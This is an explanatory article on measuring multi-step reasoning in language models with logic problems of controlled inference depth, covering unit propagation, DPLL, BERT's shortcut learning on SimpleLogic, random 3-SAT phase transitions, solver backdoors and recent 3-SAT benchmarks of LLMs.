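# Testing for multi-step reasoning with problems of controlled inference depth

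## What inference depth is, and how a shortcut can imitate it

Problems of controlled inference depth are computer-generated test questions for which the number of reasoning steps between question and answer is known in advance. Researchers use them to find out how language models arrive at their answers. A correct answer alone doesn't show this, because models learn regularities from their training text, and some of these predict the answer to a logic problem nearly as well as logic does. For example, problems with many rules may have the answer "yes" more often. If the number of steps increases while length, wording and layout stay the same, a model that works through the steps should start to behave differently from one that relies on such regularities.

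The inference depth of a problem is the number of dependent steps needed to reach the answer. A step is dependent if it uses the result of an earlier one. This definition is incomplete without specifying what counts as a step, which is cleanest to do in propositional logic.

### Clauses and forced steps

A variable in propositional logic is a statement that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or". A formula in conjunctive normal form is a list of clauses that must all be true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is called SAT, or 2-SAT if each clause has two literals and 3-SAT if each has three. Trying every assignment always works in principle, but k variables have 2^k assignments, which is more than a billion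 for 30 variables. Davis and Putnam rejected truth tables for this reason when they built a method of automatic theorem proving on conjunctive normal form in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (1960).

*The Propagation Depth of Local Consistency* (Berkholz, 2014) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as having n variables, d values that each variable may take, and a set of constraints on which values can go together. SAT is the special case with two values and clauses as constraints. A Sudoku is another, with 81 variables and nine values.

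Now take a formula with one bare fact and eight two-literal clauses:

- x1
- (not-x1 or x2)
- (not-x2 or x3)
- and so on, up to (not-x8 or x9)

Each of the longer clauses is equivalent to an implication. The clause (not-x1 or x2) excludes only the case in which x1 is true and x2 is false, so it means "if x1, then x2". Since x1 is true, not-x1 is false, and x2 must be true to satisfy the clause. That forces x3 to be true, which forces x4, and so on up to x9. Logicians call this procedure unit propagation. Whenever a clause has only one literal left that could make it true, the procedure sets that literal to true, simplifies the other clauses and checks again, without any guessing. Getting from x1 to x9 takes eight steps, which must happen in order.

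The second formula is shorter and, in one respect, harder:

- (a or b)
- (a or not-b)
- (not-a or c)
- (not-c or d)

To find out whether d must be true, we cannot start with unit propagation, because every clause has two open literals. We can instead assume that a is false. The first clause, (a or b), then requires b, and the second, (a or not-b), requires not-b, which is a contradiction. So a is true, and c and d follow by unit propagation, whatever the value of b. Together the first two clauses are equivalent to a, although a does not appear as a clause by itself. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of clauses as a building block in a 2-SAT benchmark.

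*A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) described a theorem-proving program for an IBM 704 at New York University. Its algorithm is now called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and most modern SAT solvers descend from it.

1. Apply unit propagation until nothing more follows.
2. If every clause is true, stop: the formula is satisfiable. If some clause has lost all its literals, undo the latest choice that has an untried alternative and take the alternative. If no such choice remains, stop: the formula is unsatisfiable.
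3. Otherwise pick a variable, give it a tentative value and go back to the first step.

Backtracking means undoing a choice after a contradiction. On the second formula, DPLL has nothing to propagate at first, so it tries setting a to false. This leads to the contradiction over b, so DPLL backtracks, sets a to true, and propagates c and d.

DPLL usually has one more rule. If a variable occurs with only one sign in the whole formula, the solver may set it to that sign, since doing so can never break a clause. In the second formula, d occurs only un-negated. Setting it to true removes the last clause. Now c occurs only un-negated, so the third clause can be removed too, and then the same happens with a. The solver has found a satisfying assignment without guessing, but it has not shown that d *must* be true, because it has not checked that setting d to false fails. Deciding whether the formula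 is satisfiable and deciding whether d follows can therefore differ in depth, even though the clauses are the same.

### Three things that go by the name of depth

The two formulas are difficult in different ways, and a third makes the difference clearer. It consists of the eight clauses that contain each of the variables p, q and r once, with every combination of signs. It is unsatisfiable because every assignment violates exactly one clause. Assuming p is false removes four clauses and shortens the other four to two literals, which doesn't force a value for q or r. Assuming q is also false leaves the clauses (r) and (not-r), which contradict each other. The other three combinations of values for p and q lead to the same contradiction.

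| Formula | Longest run of unit propagation | Most assumptions open at once | Branches followed to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and eight implications | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| The a, b, c, d formula | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All eight clauses on p, q, r | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The length of a forced chain, the nesting of assumptions and the number of branches can vary almost independently. A chain of a thousand implications needs no assumptions. Showing that every d is true in a hundred copies of the second formula, each with fresh variables, takes a hundred refuted guesses, but only one guess needs to be open at a time.

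Gwynne and Kullmann (2012), in *Generalising unit-refutation completeness and SLUR via nested input resolution*, give an exact theory of nesting based on a series of increasingly strong procedures. The first that makes any inferences, r1, is unit propagation. The next, r2, tests single assumptions. If setting a literal to false produces a contradiction by r1, the literal must be true. In general, r(k+1) tests an assumption by running r(k) on the formula that remains. The hardness of an unsatisfiable formula is the lowest k for which r(k) finds the contradiction, so the eight clauses on p, q and r have hardness 3. Gwynne and Kullmann show that hardness never exceeds 2 for 2-SAT formulas or 1 for Horn formulas, which have at most one un-negated literal per clause and cover ordinary if-then rules. A test built from if-then rules can therefore have chains of any length without requiring a tentative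 assumption. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) applies a related idea to logic itself. It limits the number of nested hypothetical steps to k, which produces a hierarchy of weaker logics, with classical logic as the limit when k is unbounded.

The number of branches is the least stable of the three quantities because it depends partly on luck. A solver that happened to try a = true first would satisfy the second formula without meeting a contradiction. The way a formula is presented can also matter. The Dangling Pointers blog essay *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, which discusses the 1960 paper, quotes a remark from the follow-on work that in some cases the program proved a formula or ran out of memory depending on how somebody had shuffled the punched cards.

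### Depth depends on the allowed steps

Even the plain chain has no single depth. The eight implications from x1 to x9 take eight steps if each step moves one link forward from a known fact. But a reasoner could also combine "if x1, then x2" and "if x2, then x3" into "if x1, then x3" without knowing whether x1 is true. Joining neighbours in pairs turns eight links into four, a second round turns four into two, and a third leaves the single implication "if x1, then x9". One further step applies it to the fact x1. The total work is still eight operations (seven joins and the final step), but most of the joins can happen in parallel. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a chain of 1,024 links needs only ten rounds of joining.

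Berkholz makes both parts of this precise. He studies a family of procedures with a strength setting k, which mark a partial assignment as inconsistent if it leaves some further variable with no possible value. At k = 2, the procedure may only record facts about single variables, such as "x5 cannot be false". At k = 3, it may also record facts about pairs, such as "x1 true with x3 false is impossible", which is a joined implication. He counts the total number of markings separately from the length of the longest sequence in which each marking depends on the one before. He defines propagation depth as the minimum of this length over all derivations of strength k, so depth is defined relative to the steps allowed at that strength.

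Joining in pairs does not always help. Berkholz proves that for every k there are constraint problems in which the number of nested steps is of the order n^(k−1)·d^(k−1), the same order as the maximum total number of steps. On those problems nearly everything has to happen in sequence, so running the procedure in parallel barely speeds it up.

Depth matters for language models because nearly all of them are transformers, which send their input through a fixed stack of layers, with each layer working on all positions of the text at once. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A network whose layers each move one link along a chain needs eight layers for x9, while one whose layers join links in pairs might need only about half as many. A model can get around the limit of a single pass by writing down intermediate results before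 it answers, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. This text is called a chain of thought, and the number of sequential steps can grow with its length. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. It is therefore hard to interpret a result about depth without knowing whether the model answered at once or could write out intermediate steps first.

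### How a shortcut arises: the SimpleLogic study

A model may be capable of carrying out the steps of an inference and still not learn to do so. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the classic demonstration. It used BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018 that is tiny by present standards and answers in one forward pass, with no chain of thought. The result is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but it is still a good account of how shortcuts get into a test.

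Their SimpleLogic problems consist of facts ("Alice is happy"), if-then rules with one to three conditions, and a query that either follows or does not. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, treated as labels without meaning. All the rules are Horn clauses, so unit propagation can solve every problem without making assumptions. Depth runs from 0 to 6. For a query that follows, it is the depth of the shallowest proof. For one that does not, the researchers find the depth at which each possible proof first fails and take the largest.

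Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT can represent the right procedure. They set the network's parameters by hand so that the first layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one round of inference. This hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. In general, a version with n layers can handle n − 2 steps.

They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples generated in two ways. The first method, Rule-Priority, picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. The second, Label-Priority, decides at random which adjectives will be true and then picks facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in the space, and the correct procedure for solving the problems is the same for both. Each training set drew on 560,000 examples, spread evenly over the seven depths. The table gives the accuracy in percent at each depth. The last row is for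 a model trained on both kinds of example and tested on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority with more alternative proofs per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
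| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The first row alone would lead almost anyone to conclude, wrongly, that the model carries out the steps. Accuracy is close to perfect and falls gently with depth, as one would expect from a reasoner that makes occasional mistakes. The second row shows the same model on problems drawn the other way, and its accuracy at depth 6 is not far above chance. In the third row, accuracy is lowest at depth 2 and then rises, but a model that carried out the steps would have no reason to do better at depth 6 than at depth 2.

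BERT may instead have learned to use the number of rules. Adding a rule to a problem can add conclusions but never remove one, so problems with more rules tend to have more queries that follow. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A model can roughly count rules without applying any of them. The pattern comes from logic itself, not from a mistake in building the dataset, and it appears under both sampling methods and under uniform sampling. Its exact shape differs between methods, though, so a model that relies on it fails when the method changes.

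To check whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. When they tested the model trained on the original data on this balanced data, its accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still far short of solving them.

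### Why balancing one feature leaves the rest

The number of facts is a cue for the same reason as the number of rules. The average number of conditions per rule is also a cue, but in the opposite direction, because a rule with three conditions fires less often than a rule with one. A combination of cues can predict the answer much better than any one of them. Among Rule-Priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". The share rises to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also falls in a certain band, and to 99.1% among those that meet both conditions and have exactly 58 rules.

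These shares determine how many problems must be generated to balance each group. If a fraction p of the problems in a group have the answer "true", making half of them "false" without shrinking the group takes 1/(2(1−p)) times as many generated problems. That is about 5.5 times as many for the first group, 20 for the second and 55.6 for the third. Even balancing the number of rules alone, up to 80 rules, required generating 5.6 million examples, and going up to 110 would have required roughly 56 million. Nobody can list all the features in advance, either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them jointly is infeasible, which seems right for the method they used, random sampling followed by filtering.

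Designing the problems to exclude shortcuts works better than filtering, but a designed problem can still contain a shortcut. Suppose we want a version of the first formula in which x9 does not follow. Reversing one link, so that "if x4, then x5" becomes "if x5, then x4", breaks the chain without changing the length or the number of clauses. But x4 then occurs only un-negated and x5 only negated, while in the intact chain each occurs once with each sign, so a model could spot the break by counting signs. A better design uses two chains, x1 to x9 and y1 to y9, with only x1 given as a fact. The chains run straight in one version and cross in the middle in the other, where x4 leads to y5 and y4 leads to x5, so x9 no longer follows. Every variable occurs equally often and with the same signs in both versions. Once the generator has shuffled the clauses and given the variables random names, the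 way to tell the versions apart is to follow the links.

### What each hypothesis predicts

One simple way to vary depth while keeping the surface fixed is to change the query. With the same nine clauses, "does x2 follow?" has depth 1, "does x5 follow?" has depth 4, and "does x9 follow?" has depth 8.

If a model works through the steps, its accuracy should depend on depth and on little else. Its accuracy need not be perfect, since a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete eight steps in a row about 92% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. The model should also do more work on deeper problems, which in a reasoning model means a longer chain of thought. Renaming the variables should make no difference. Es-sebbani and colleagues make a similar prediction, that performance should stay stable under changes that preserve a formula's meaning and should get worse mainly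 when its structure gets harder.

If a model relies on shallow heuristics, its accuracy should depend on surface features rather than inference depth. Accuracy may be very high where those features predict the answer, but it should drop to the guessing rate where they don't, whatever the depth. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that a formula's length could be such a cue in random 3-SAT, where formulas with many clauses per variable are nearly always unsatisfiable. Mixed cases are also likely. A model might carry out the first few steps properly and then guess, which would give high accuracy up to some depth and a sharp fall beyond it.

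A decline in accuracy with depth is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it is consistent with both hypotheses. The first two rows of the BERT table show how a shortcut can produce such a decline. Whether the decline persists when surface features are held fixed, and the level to which accuracy falls, are stronger evidence.

The score a model can get by guessing depends on the scoring method. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, pair each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single edit, such as one flipped sign, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but none of the pairs, and independent coin tosses would get 25% of the pairs on average. The pair score cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the kind of formula it handles worse, so a bias towards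 one answer cannot inflate it.

A real search can also be sensitive to how a problem is presented. DPLL can take longer when the clauses are reordered, as the story of the punched cards shows, and renaming variables affects a solver that always branches on the alphabetically first one. Given enough time and memory, though, the answer should stay the same. In tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues on four openly available reasoning models of up to 120 billion parameters, reordering the clauses changed accuracy significantly in every family of formulas tested, while six different sentence templates for the same clauses gave similar scores. The similar scores across templates are consistent with a model that extracts the clauses and works on them. The effect of order could come from a shortcut, or from a real search that ran out of space or made a mistake, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between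 these explanations.

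## Phase transitions: how random constraint problems become hard

The chain from x1 to x9 has a known depth because its designer added the links one by one. With random generation, the experimenter chooses only the problem's size and how tightly its constraints bind, and the difficulty follows statistically from those two choices. The standard example is random 3-SAT.

To generate a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, a program builds each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Ten variables form 120 trios, each with eight possible patterns of negation, which gives 960 possible clauses. In *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) exclude repeated clauses, while Hazra and colleagues allow them. The choice makes little difference in large formulas. The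 clause density is α = m/n, so a formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses has density 4.3.

Adding a clause can only remove solutions, so the share of satisfiable formulas falls as the ratio of clauses to variables rises. For large formulas, this share drops abruptly, and solvers take longest around the drop.

### Easy, hard, easy

Graph colouring is the problem of deciding whether K colours are enough to colour the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes match. With three or more colours it is NP-complete, as is 3-SAT, so a fast algorithm for every case would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one. Yet simple backtracking programs had coloured nearly all the random graphs that researchers gave them. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, set out to find the hard cases. They first simplified each graph,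 for instance by deleting any node with fewer than K neighbours, since such a node can always be coloured at the end. These simplifications alone solved every "hard" graph they had built by hand.

Among the random graphs that remained after simplification, the probability of a 3-colouring dropped from almost 1 to almost 0 at an average of about 5.4 connections per node, and search effort peaked at the same place. Cheeseman and colleagues found similar peaks for K-SAT, for round trips through a network and for the travelling salesman problem. Their samples were small, with each point on the colouring curve averaging about five graphs. The curve has no points inside the transition because those required too much computation.

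In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) varied the clause density of random formulas in large-scale experiments. The effort required by a Davis-Putnam-type solver was low at low density, peaked at about 4.3, where roughly half the formulas were satisfiable, and fell at higher densities. Crawford and Auton (1996) traced the curve for 200 variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen reproduced it in 2026 for 75 variables with MiniSat, a solver that also learns a new clause from each contradiction. The median number of branching decisions still peaked near 4.26, so the peak is not specific to the algorithms of 1992.

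### Counting the expected solutions

A short calculation limits where the transition can be. Each clause excludes one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8 and m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, which gives

expected number of solutions = 2^n · (7/8)^m = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

The probability that a formula has a solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, because every satisfiable formula adds at least 1 to the total being averaged. If 2 · (7/8)^α is below 1, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the probability. The expression equals 1 at α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density, large random formulas are almost always unsatisfiable.

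The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions can raise the average. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 12.8, yet formulas at this density rarely have any. If one formula in a hundred is satisfiable, the satisfiable ones must average about 1,280 solutions.

Solutions come in clumps. Flipping one variable in a solution breaks a clause only if that variable supplied the clause's only true literal, which holds for one in seven of the clauses that contain it. At density 4.27, a variable occurs in about 13 clauses, so flipping it breaks 1.8 of them on average and has about a 16% chance of breaking none. A solution of a 100-variable formula therefore has about 16 neighbouring solutions that differ from it in a single variable.

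We get a better estimate by counting fewer solutions from each clump. We count a solution only if switching any one of its false variables to true would break a clause. Every satisfiable formula has such a solution, because we can start from any solution and keep switching variables to true until any further switch would break a clause. Above a density of about 4.67, the expected number of these solutions tends to zero as the formulas grow.

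Physicists predicted the value 4.267 by estimating how many clusters of solutions remain as clauses are added (Panchenko, 2026, *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*). For decades, nobody could prove that 3-SAT had a fixed threshold. Friedgut had shown that the transition narrows as n grows, but its position might have kept moving. Carenini proved in 2026 that the threshold is fixed, and OpenAI's internal model produced another proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

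The threshold's exact value is still partly open. Vorobyev proved an upper bound in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), which cites an older proof that the threshold is at least 3.52. Weeks later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev lowered the upper bound to 4.26678429403, which matches the physicists' prediction to the digits given. A matching lower bound has been proved only for clauses with sufficiently many literals.

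### Small formulas

A small formula can be in the "hard region" by density and still be easy to solve. With 10 variables and 43 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 1,024 · (7/8)^43, or about 3.3 among 1,024 assignments. Checking every assignment against every clause takes at most 44,032 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The formulas on which Hazra and colleagues tested language models were this small, with at most 10 variables. At 75 variables there are about 3.8 × 10^22 assignments, too many to check exhaustively.

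Small formulas also make the transition less sharp. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, a 1992 technical report from the University of California, Santa Cruz, gives results for different numbers of variables, n. As n increases, the share of satisfiable formulas rises at densities below 4.2 and falls at densities above it. The curve gets steeper with n and becomes a step only in the limit.

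Whether the generator allows repeated clauses can also shift the halfway point. With three variables there are only eight possible clauses, and a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains all of them. If the generator excludes repeats, the formula always becomes unsatisfiable at the eighth clause, a density of 2.7. If it allows repeats, it needs about 22 clauses on average to produce all eight, a density above 7. An experimenter who uses small formulas therefore has to measure the density at which half of them are satisfiable instead of assuming it is 4.27.

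### Constrainedness

Clause density applies only to formulas with a fixed number of literals per clause. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, generalised it to other constraint satisfaction problems with a measure called κ (kappa):

κ = 1 − log2(expected number of solutions) / N,

where N is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible assignments. If every assignment is a solution, κ is 0. If the expected number of solutions is 1, κ is 1. For 3-SAT, N is n and the logarithm of the expected number is n − m · log2(8/7), so κ = α · log2(8/7), or about 0.193α. At the threshold this is 0.193 × 4.267, or about 0.82, while κ = 1 corresponds to the first estimate of 5.19.

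For a general CSP, suppose constraint c forbids a fraction p_c of the value combinations it applies to, and variable v has d_v possible values. Then κ is the sum of log2(1/(1 − p_c)) over all constraints, divided by the sum of log2(d_v) over all variables.

A problem with 20 variables and ten values per variable has a κ of about 1 if each of the 190 pairs of variables has a constraint that forbids about 22% of value pairs. κ is also about 1 if only 38 pairs have a constraint and each forbids about 70%. The two kinds of problem would look quite different on the page, so a test designer can vary a problem's appearance while keeping its expected number of solutions fixed by holding κ constant.

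Gent and colleagues compared the values of κ at which solutions typically disappear:

| Problem | κ at the transition |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 0.82 |
| Colouring a graph with three colours | 0.84 |
| Splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums | 0.96 |
| Travelling salesman with a limit on the length of the tour | 0.75 |

They obtained the last value from random problems with 6 to 48 cities. At κ = 0.75, about 45% of the problems had a short enough tour at every size except the smallest. The curves for different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against the distance of κ from 0.75, multiplied by the square root of N, so the transition becomes half as wide when N quadruples.

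Gent and colleagues stress that κ describes a way of generating problems, not an individual problem. Two formulas with 10 variables and 43 clauses from the same generator have the same κ, even if one has no solutions and the other has 20.

### Why search peaks at the transition

The simplest backtracking solver sets variables in a fixed order and turns back when all three literals of some clause are false. Once it has set j of the n variables, about (j/n)^3 of the clauses contain only variables that already have values. The expected number of partial assignments that still violate nothing is therefore about

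2^j · (7/8)^(m · (j/n)^3).

With 100 variables and 427 clauses, this number peaks at several trillion, after the solver has set about 64 variables. With 1,000 clauses, it peaks at a few hundred million, after about 42 variables. Contradictions come earlier at high density, so the search tree is smaller. At low density the tree is even larger than at the threshold, but the solver searches only a tiny part of it before finding one of the many solutions. Effort is greatest near the threshold, where the tree is still large and the solver may have to search most of it. Unit propagation and learned clauses reduce these numbers enormously, but effort still peaks near the threshold.

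The backbone of a satisfiable formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Gamarnik calls these variables frozen and uses them to explain how a formula becomes unsatisfiable. A new clause removes the last solutions only if each of its three variables is frozen at the value that does not satisfy the clause. If a fraction b of the variables is frozen, this happens with a probability of about (b/2)^3, which is 1 in 8,000 when a tenth of the variables are frozen and 1 in 64 when half are.

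Gamarnik also bounds how long a large backbone can last as clauses accumulate. The average fraction of frozen variables at each number of clauses, counting unsatisfiable formulas as having none, adds up to at most a constant times n^(1/3) over all clause counts, even though the number of clauses runs up to a multiple of n. Large backbones are therefore confined to a narrow range of clause counts. Adding clauses can only freeze more variables while the formula remains satisfiable, so this range comes just before the last solution disappears.

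A wrong guess about a backbone variable rules out every solution. Near the threshold, the solver may not detect the mistake until it has set many more variables, and it must then refute every continuation before undoing the guess. Cheeseman and colleagues observed this in a colouring algorithm, which sometimes backtracked all the way to its first choice. They attributed this to near-solutions, which look correct until the colouring is almost complete.

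Solutions near the threshold are rare only relative to the number of possible assignments. According to *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025), a large satisfiable formula typically has exponentially many solutions right up to the threshold. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the expected number is over 200,000, out of about 10^30 assignments. This scarcity doesn't fully explain the peak in difficulty. Cheeseman and colleagues also found the peak in graphs they had built to have a solution, and for some search methods it persists when the number of solutions is held constant.

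### Backdoors

Industrial formulas are often far easier than random ones of the same size. By 2003, solvers in areas such as planning could handle up to a million variables and five million constraints. Williams, Gomes and Selman attributed this to hidden structure in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given suitable values, lets a fast procedure such as unit propagation solve the rest without guessing.

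In *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, Gaspers (2013) defines backdoors relative to a class of formulas that are easy to solve. A set of variables is a weak backdoor if at least one way of setting them leaves an easy, satisfiable formula. It is a strong backdoor if every way of setting them leaves an easy formula, satisfiable or not. A weak backdoor helps find a solution, and a strong one also helps show that none exists.

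Three formulas from the previous section show how backdoors differ from backbones, if "easy" means that unit propagation settles the formula:

- In the chain from x1 to x9, all nine variables belong to the backbone, but propagation needs no guesses, so the smallest backdoor is empty.
- In the formula on a, b, c and d, the backbone consists of a, c and d. The single variable a is a strong backdoor, because setting it to false leads to a contradiction and setting it to true leads to a solution.
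- The eight clauses on p, q and r have no solutions and hence no backbone. Any two of the variables form a strong backdoor.

Given a strong backdoor of b variables, a solver needs at most 2^b runs of propagation. If only the backdoor's size is known, the solver can try every set of b variables. For three variables out of 100, this takes at most 161,700 × 8 runs, or about 1.3 million, far fewer than the 2^100 possible assignments. Many structured problems have small backdoors, but random 3-SAT formulas generally do not.

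Backdoor size is a closer measure of search depth than clause density is, because it counts the guesses a solver must make along a branch before propagation can finish. It can still overstate how much search a formula needs. A hundred separate copies of the formula on a, b, c and d have no backdoor smaller than 100 variables, but a solver can settle the copies one at a time. Finding the smallest backdoor is also computationally hard in general, so an experimenter who wants to control backdoor size would do better to build the backdoor into the formula than to look for it afterwards.

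### 2-SAT has a transition without exponential search

Random 2-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at a density α of exactly 1 clause per variable. Each clause (x or y) is equivalent to two implications, "if not x, then y" and "if not y, then x". A formula with m clauses and n variables therefore has 2m implications and 2n literals, an average of α implications per literal.

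If the density α is below 1, a chain of implications tends to stop early. Starting from one literal, we can expect to reach about 1/(1 − α) literals, including the first, which is 2 at density 0.5 and 10 at density 0.9. Above density 1, chains can spread through a large part of the formula. Some variable then almost certainly implies its own negation and is implied by it, which is the only way a 2-SAT formula can be unsatisfiable. An algorithm can look for such loops in time proportional to the length of the formula, so the total work stays small even though longer chains mean more steps in sequence.

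Cheeseman and colleagues reported that 2-SAT has no phase boundary and conjectured that problems solvable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) either have no transition or have one only at a bounded size. Chvátal and Reed refuted the conjecture in 1992 by proving the 2-SAT threshold. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues found another counterexample in *The Constrainedness of Arc Consistency*. Arc consistency means that every value of a variable is compatible with some value of each variable it shares a constraint with. Establishing it takes polynomial time, but the work still peaks at a transition, and κ predicts its position. Since polynomial-time problems can have transitions too, a transition does not show that a problem requires extensive search.

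2-SAT also shows a weakness of counting expected solutions. A 2-SAT clause excludes a quarter of the assignments, so the expected number of solutions falls below 1 at a density of about 2.41, more than twice the true threshold. At the true threshold, κ is only 0.42, well outside the range in the table. The expected number doesn't reflect the loops of implications that make most formulas unsatisfiable.

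The best practical algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time in the worst case. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time for any algorithm must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some c above 0, where n is the number of variables. Two papers disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, but their algorithms are of no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of one would overtake the best earlier algorithms only beyond 2^(8.6 billion) variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker hypothesis, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), remains plausible. The contrast between 2-SAT and 3-SAT still holds for test problems that fit in a prompt.

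### Clause density as a measure of difficulty

The easy-hard-easy curve describes typical instances, and individual ones can be much easier or harder. Gent and Walsh (1996) showed that several types of random formula, including 3-SAT, have regions where most instances are easy and a few are extraordinarily hard. In the travelling salesman experiments by Gent and colleagues, more than half of the problems required no backtracking even at the transition, so the researchers had to plot the 90th percentile of search cost to see a peak. To grade individual problems, an experimenter needs to run a solver on each one and record how many times the solver reaches a contradiction, known as the conflict count.

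The effort needed to solve a problem depends on the solver as well as the problem. Demopoulos, San Miguel Aguirre and colleagues asked at what density the time to solve random 3-SAT changes from polynomial to exponential in n, and found that this density differed between solvers. A satisfiable formula has no minimum amount of search, since a solver that makes lucky guesses can avoid every contradiction.

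Luck helps a solver less when a formula is unsatisfiable. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that a Davis-Putnam solver that refutes a formula also produces a proof in a system called resolution, so the length of the shortest such proof sets a minimum for the solver's running time. For random 3-SAT at any fixed density above the threshold, this length grows exponentially with n, though more slowly at higher densities. The second "easy" region, where density is high, is therefore easy only in comparison with the peak.

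The most serious problem for testing language models is that counting a formula's clauses and variables reveals its density. At 75 variables and density 5.5, the expected number of solutions implies that at most about 5% of formulas are satisfiable, so a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" will be right at least about 95% of the time. Near the threshold, the same strategy does no better than chance, and search is also hardest there. We would therefore expect accuracy to drop around density 4.27 both for a model that searches and sometimes fails and for one that only estimates the density. Testing with matched pairs like those of Zhang, Chen and Chen can distinguish the two, because both formulas in a pair have almost the same density.

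## Random 3-SAT as a test of language models

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and five weaker models on random 3-SAT formulas and concluded that language models are incapable of the reasoning that 3-SAT requires. Hazra and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in April 2025, but made an exception for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which they thought had at least partly learned to search.

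### Formulas posed as menus

The researchers generated 60,000 formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, and drew about 5,000 of them for the 2025 tests. MiniSat determined whether each formula was satisfiable, and another program counted its solutions.

Each prompt presented a formula in one of two formats. In the menu format, each variable is a food and each clause is a diner. The clause (nachos or ratatouille or not-pie) becomes a diner who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. This diner is content if the group orders at least one of the liked foods or leaves out the pie. The model has to list which foods to order and which to leave out so that everyone is content, or return two empty lists if that is impossible. The other format gives the clauses as lists of integers, with −4 for not-x4. The task was either to determine only whether a solution exists (the decision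 version) or to find one (the search version).

In the search version, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region between them. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help there. R1 also did worse in the hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions.

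GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy reached nearly 100% at every density when it only had to translate the menus into clauses and MiniSat solved them. Misreading the menus therefore does not explain the failures, at least for this model.

Hazra and colleagues also plotted accuracy on satisfiable formulas against r, the fraction of assignments that are solutions. A model that tries k random assignments and checks each one would find a solution with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k, so its accuracy would depend on r. Twenty tries would succeed 99% of the time when r is 0.2, but only 18% of the time when r is 0.01. The other models' accuracy rose with r, whereas R1's was about the same at every value, as one would expect from a solver that keeps going until it finds a solution.

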